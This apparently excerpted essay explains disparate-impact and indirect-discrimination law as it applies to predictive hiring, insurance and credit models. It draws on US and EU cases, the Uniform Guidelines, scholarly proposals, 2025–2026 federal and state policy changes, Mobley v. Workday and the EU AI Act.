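The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had long confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for better jobs. It introduced the test on the day Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, took effect. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

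The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, because neither requirement was significantly related to how well people did the work. White employees hired earlier without diplomas were doing the same jobs well.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law review article on AI in hiring, describes the steps of a case:

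1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it has a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by naming an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refused to adopt.

Title VII requires the applicant to show that the practice causes the gap, but the employer may be able to defend the practice by showing a correlation.

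### How an employer validates a test

In the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies explained what such an answer should contain. They generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The hypothetical hiring model without a group column selected 45% of applicants from group A and 5% from group B. B's rate was one-ninth of A's, so the firm would have to justify the model.

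One accepted justification is a study showing that scores correlate with important parts of job performance. The correlation must be statistically significant, with at most a one in 20 probability that it arose by chance, but the employer doesn't have to explain why it exists.

In a large study, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. With n employees, a correlation of about 2/√n is enough. For 10,000 employees that is 0.02, which means the score accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they warn employers to expect close review if a large study finds a weak correlation and the test has a large adverse impact.

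The EEOC's Guidelines are stricter about the label. Under them, employers should examine every measure of performance for anything that would unfairly change one group's scores, and be especially careful with supervisors' ratings. The people studied should also resemble the people who normally apply. These requirements match two of the four conditions for relying on a forecast.

An employer may use some labels, including absences and length of service, without a full analysis of the job, but is still supposed to check them for bias. Length of service can reflect discrimination even though it looks objective. If managers made women miserable until they left, a model trained on length of service would predict that women would be bad hires.

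### Would a biased model pass?

Barocas and Selbst argued in 2016 that a model trained on biased data could often survive a disparate-impact case. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An employer has wide freedom to decide what makes a good employee, as long as the standard relates to the job.
2. A model that predicts this standard accurately will usually count as job related.
3. The applicant then has to find a less discriminatory alternative, which is difficult without the employer's data.
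4. Title VII would therefore often permit a model whose correlations come from past prejudice.

If supervisors' ratings are biased, a model that predicts them will still pass a validation study based on the same ratings. Under the Guidelines, the employer should check the ratings for bias, but even an honest check may miss it.

The employment law scholar Pauline Kim replied in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that the usual test is circular for such models, because developers build them by searching for correlations with the label. Finding a correlation afterwards therefore proves very little. She pointed out that Title VII also forbids employers to "classify" workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. On her reading, an employer whose model has this effect should have to show that the data are accurate and representative, and that the model measures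 something meaningful about the job.

Barocas and Selbst seem right about the risk that courts will accept a good validation result, and Kim seems right that courts should ask for more. The Guidelines already require some of the checks she wants, so her demand is less radical than it sounds. But courts don't have to adopt her proposed reading of the statute.

### Accurate averages that did not save a rule

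Courts have been much less tolerant when the protected attribute itself was an input. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay 14.84% more into their pensions than men, because women live longer on average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the average was true but still found the practice unlawful, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. The ruling covered employers, and the Court said it did not mean to transform the insurance industry.

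An EU directive banned sex-based insurance prices but let member states exempt insurers that had accurate statistics showing that sex was a determining factor in risk. The European Court of Justice struck down this exemption in *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer organisation, with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned fairly narrowly that an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser in the case, had gone further, arguing that a merely statistical link between sex and risk could not justify different prices.

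In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered the case of a man who had been refused credit to buy building materials. The lender's scoring system used his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish. The lender had relied on statistics about other people without examining his own income or finances. The tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the lender with a fine of €100,000 if the practice continued.

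All three decisions depended on the direct use of a protected attribute, but *Griggs* did not. Duke Power lost that case because it could not show that its requirements predicted good work. American employment law has no general rule against compounding an injustice, so if diplomas had predicted good work, the company might have won even though segregated and underfunded schools helped to explain why so few Black men had them.

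### When the proxy works because it is a proxy

An employer or insurer that drops the protected attribute can end up using it indirectly. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define a neutral practice that harms a protected group as *proxy discrimination* only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because it harms that group. The firm doesn't have to intend this or even know about it.

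They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which are inherited and raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry a variant, so the insurer is discriminating by genetics through a proxy. It is probably not discriminating by race in this sense, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because membership would predict claims equally well if the model already took race into account.

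To see how the test works, suppose carriers cost the insurer an average of $700 a year and other customers $200. If 40% of the group's members are carriers, and 2% of everyone else, a model without genetic data will price members at $400 and others at $210. If the model had genetic data, membership would add nothing to its predictions, and the weight on membership would fall to zero.

One remedy that Prince and Schwarcz discuss is to require models that isolate the predictive power of permitted features. The insurer would train its model with the genetic data, then price every customer as if she had the average genetic risk. If one customer in ten belonged to the group, everyone would pay $229. But the insurer would first have to collect the genetic information that the law requires it to ignore.

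Another option is to require a potential causal connection between each feature and the outcome. Joining a Facebook group doesn't cause cancer, so the insurer would have to drop that feature. This requirement goes further than the "rational explanation" in the draft revision of the actuaries' standard, ASOP 12, and directly contradicts the correlation defence. But low income can plausibly cause missed payments, so a bank could keep using income even where discrimination had reduced it.

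Prince and Schwarcz list ordinary disparate-impact law among the ineffective remedies. That is plausible, because a proxy of this kind does predict what the firm wants to know, and predictive value is often enough to justify a neutral practice.

### Fairness tests that preserve the past

EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless its user shows that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Predictive accuracy can help show this, but the user must also consider whether a less harmful rule would achieve the same aim.

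Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that EU law aims at *substantive equality*, which goes further than treating similar people alike because it means changing the conditions that hold some groups back. They therefore object to many of the measures that developers use to show that a model is fair. A measure is *bias preserving* if a model that copied the labels perfectly would always satisfy it, and *bias transforming* if such a model could still fail it.

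In the invented hiring example, a system that perfectly copies the managers' decisions selects everyone they hired in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity as measured by those decisions. But it fails demographic parity, because it selects 40% of applicants from group A and only 20% from group B.

Wachter and colleagues argue that a user who relies on a bias-preserving measure may still have produced a gap that requires legal justification, though they don't claim that such measures are illegal. They recommend bias-transforming measures instead. Their argument is a good answer to a developer who offers equal error rates as proof of fairness. It is less clear that EU courts would accept every attempt to correct such a gap. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented.

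### Washington turns against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an order against disparate-impact liability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that such liability forces institutions to rebalance their results by race. According to Holland & Knight's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), the order directed agencies to make enforcement a low priority and the attorney general to start repealing the rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

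The Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). The change affects schools, state and local agencies and other recipients of federal funding. The department did not invite public comment first, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

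The department turned to employment in June 2026 with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It describes disparate impact only as a tool for uncovering probable intentional discrimination. Under the opinion, aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures would be presumed job related, and an employer would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. The opinion also rejects the Guidelines' validation requirements as unlawful. This standard is even less demanding than the correlation defence, which at least requires a model to be accurate.

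The opinion's better argument is about the pressure on employers to take race into account. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. Title VII also forbids employers to use different cut-offs for different races on employment tests. Some repairs for biased models, such as the group-specific cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues proposed, may therefore be illegal in American hiring. Correcting the label doesn't raise the same problem, because every applicant still faces the same rule.

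The opinion is much less convincing about what employers must prove, because Congress chose the words "business necessity", which require more than convenience. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable.

Federal agencies have nevertheless begun to act on it. The OPM, which manages the federal workforce, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its own version, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rescission would spare employers some burdensome paperwork but remove the clearest federal instruction to check a performance measure for bias.

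### Does correcting bias make a model untruthful?

In a December 2025 order, the president also warned that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. He told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception.

A correction can make an output more or less truthful, depending on what the output is supposed to describe. Replacing the label in the health tool that predicted costs made its scores more truthful about patients' needs. The federal argument is stronger if the label is sound. A bank that raised one group's repayment forecasts to match another's would misreport the risk. It could instead keep the forecasts and change its lending policy without making any output false.

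Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to Colorado employers.

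Connecticut, by contrast, has apparently barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If so, an employer there could no longer blame the software, but might still argue that the software's choices were job related.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about AI hiring tools is still undecided. Derek Mobley and other applicants are suing Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

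Workday's latest arguments are not really about accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November, in which the company asks the judge to break up the age group and refuse broader group claims. Workday argues that:

- its customers, not Workday, decide whom to reject;
- nothing shows that its AI features scored most of the people who joined;
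- the applicants' expert had no age data to analyse and gave no opinion on causation;
- applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last point is a causal argument, because it suggests that people would have been rejected without the software. It is weak evidence by itself, since most applications fail at any employer, and employers that switched the features on may differ from those that didn't. Comparing rejection rates for similar applicants of different ages would be more informative, but requires the missing age data.

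Workday has also argued that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII doesn't address age claims. The judge has scheduled a hearing on Workday's two November filings for 9 March 2027.

### Europe's data rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many models used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare, to examine their data before anyone sues. They must consider what the data are supposed to measure, check for biases that are likely to cause discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, creating a feedback loop.

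These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make it easier to compare how a model treats different groups. Until the high-risk rules apply, people in the EU can still rely on its discrimination laws.

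The Act requires a developer to state what the data measure and to look for discrimination in them, so the developer can't defend a system simply by saying that it only finds correlations. The Act doesn't require the developer to explain why each feature predicts the label.

### Where the defence succeeds

The same argument can win or lose depending on the input, the label and the place:

| The model | In an American hiring case | Under EU discrimination law |
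|---|---|---|
| Uses race or sex as an input | Accuracy is generally no defence | Accuracy is generally no defence |
| Uses neutral features and predicts a sound label | Usually succeeds, unless the applicant finds an equally good and less harmful alternative | Can succeed, if the model is also an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |
| Uses neutral features and predicts a biased label | Should fail, but may succeed if nobody can prove the bias | Should fail, but the bias may be just as hard to prove |

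An employer with a sound label and a neutral, accurate model is therefore in a strong position in the United States, even if past discrimination produced the differences that the model detects. The defence is weakest when the employer can't say what its label measures. But to find that out, an applicant may need records that only the employer or its software supplier holds.
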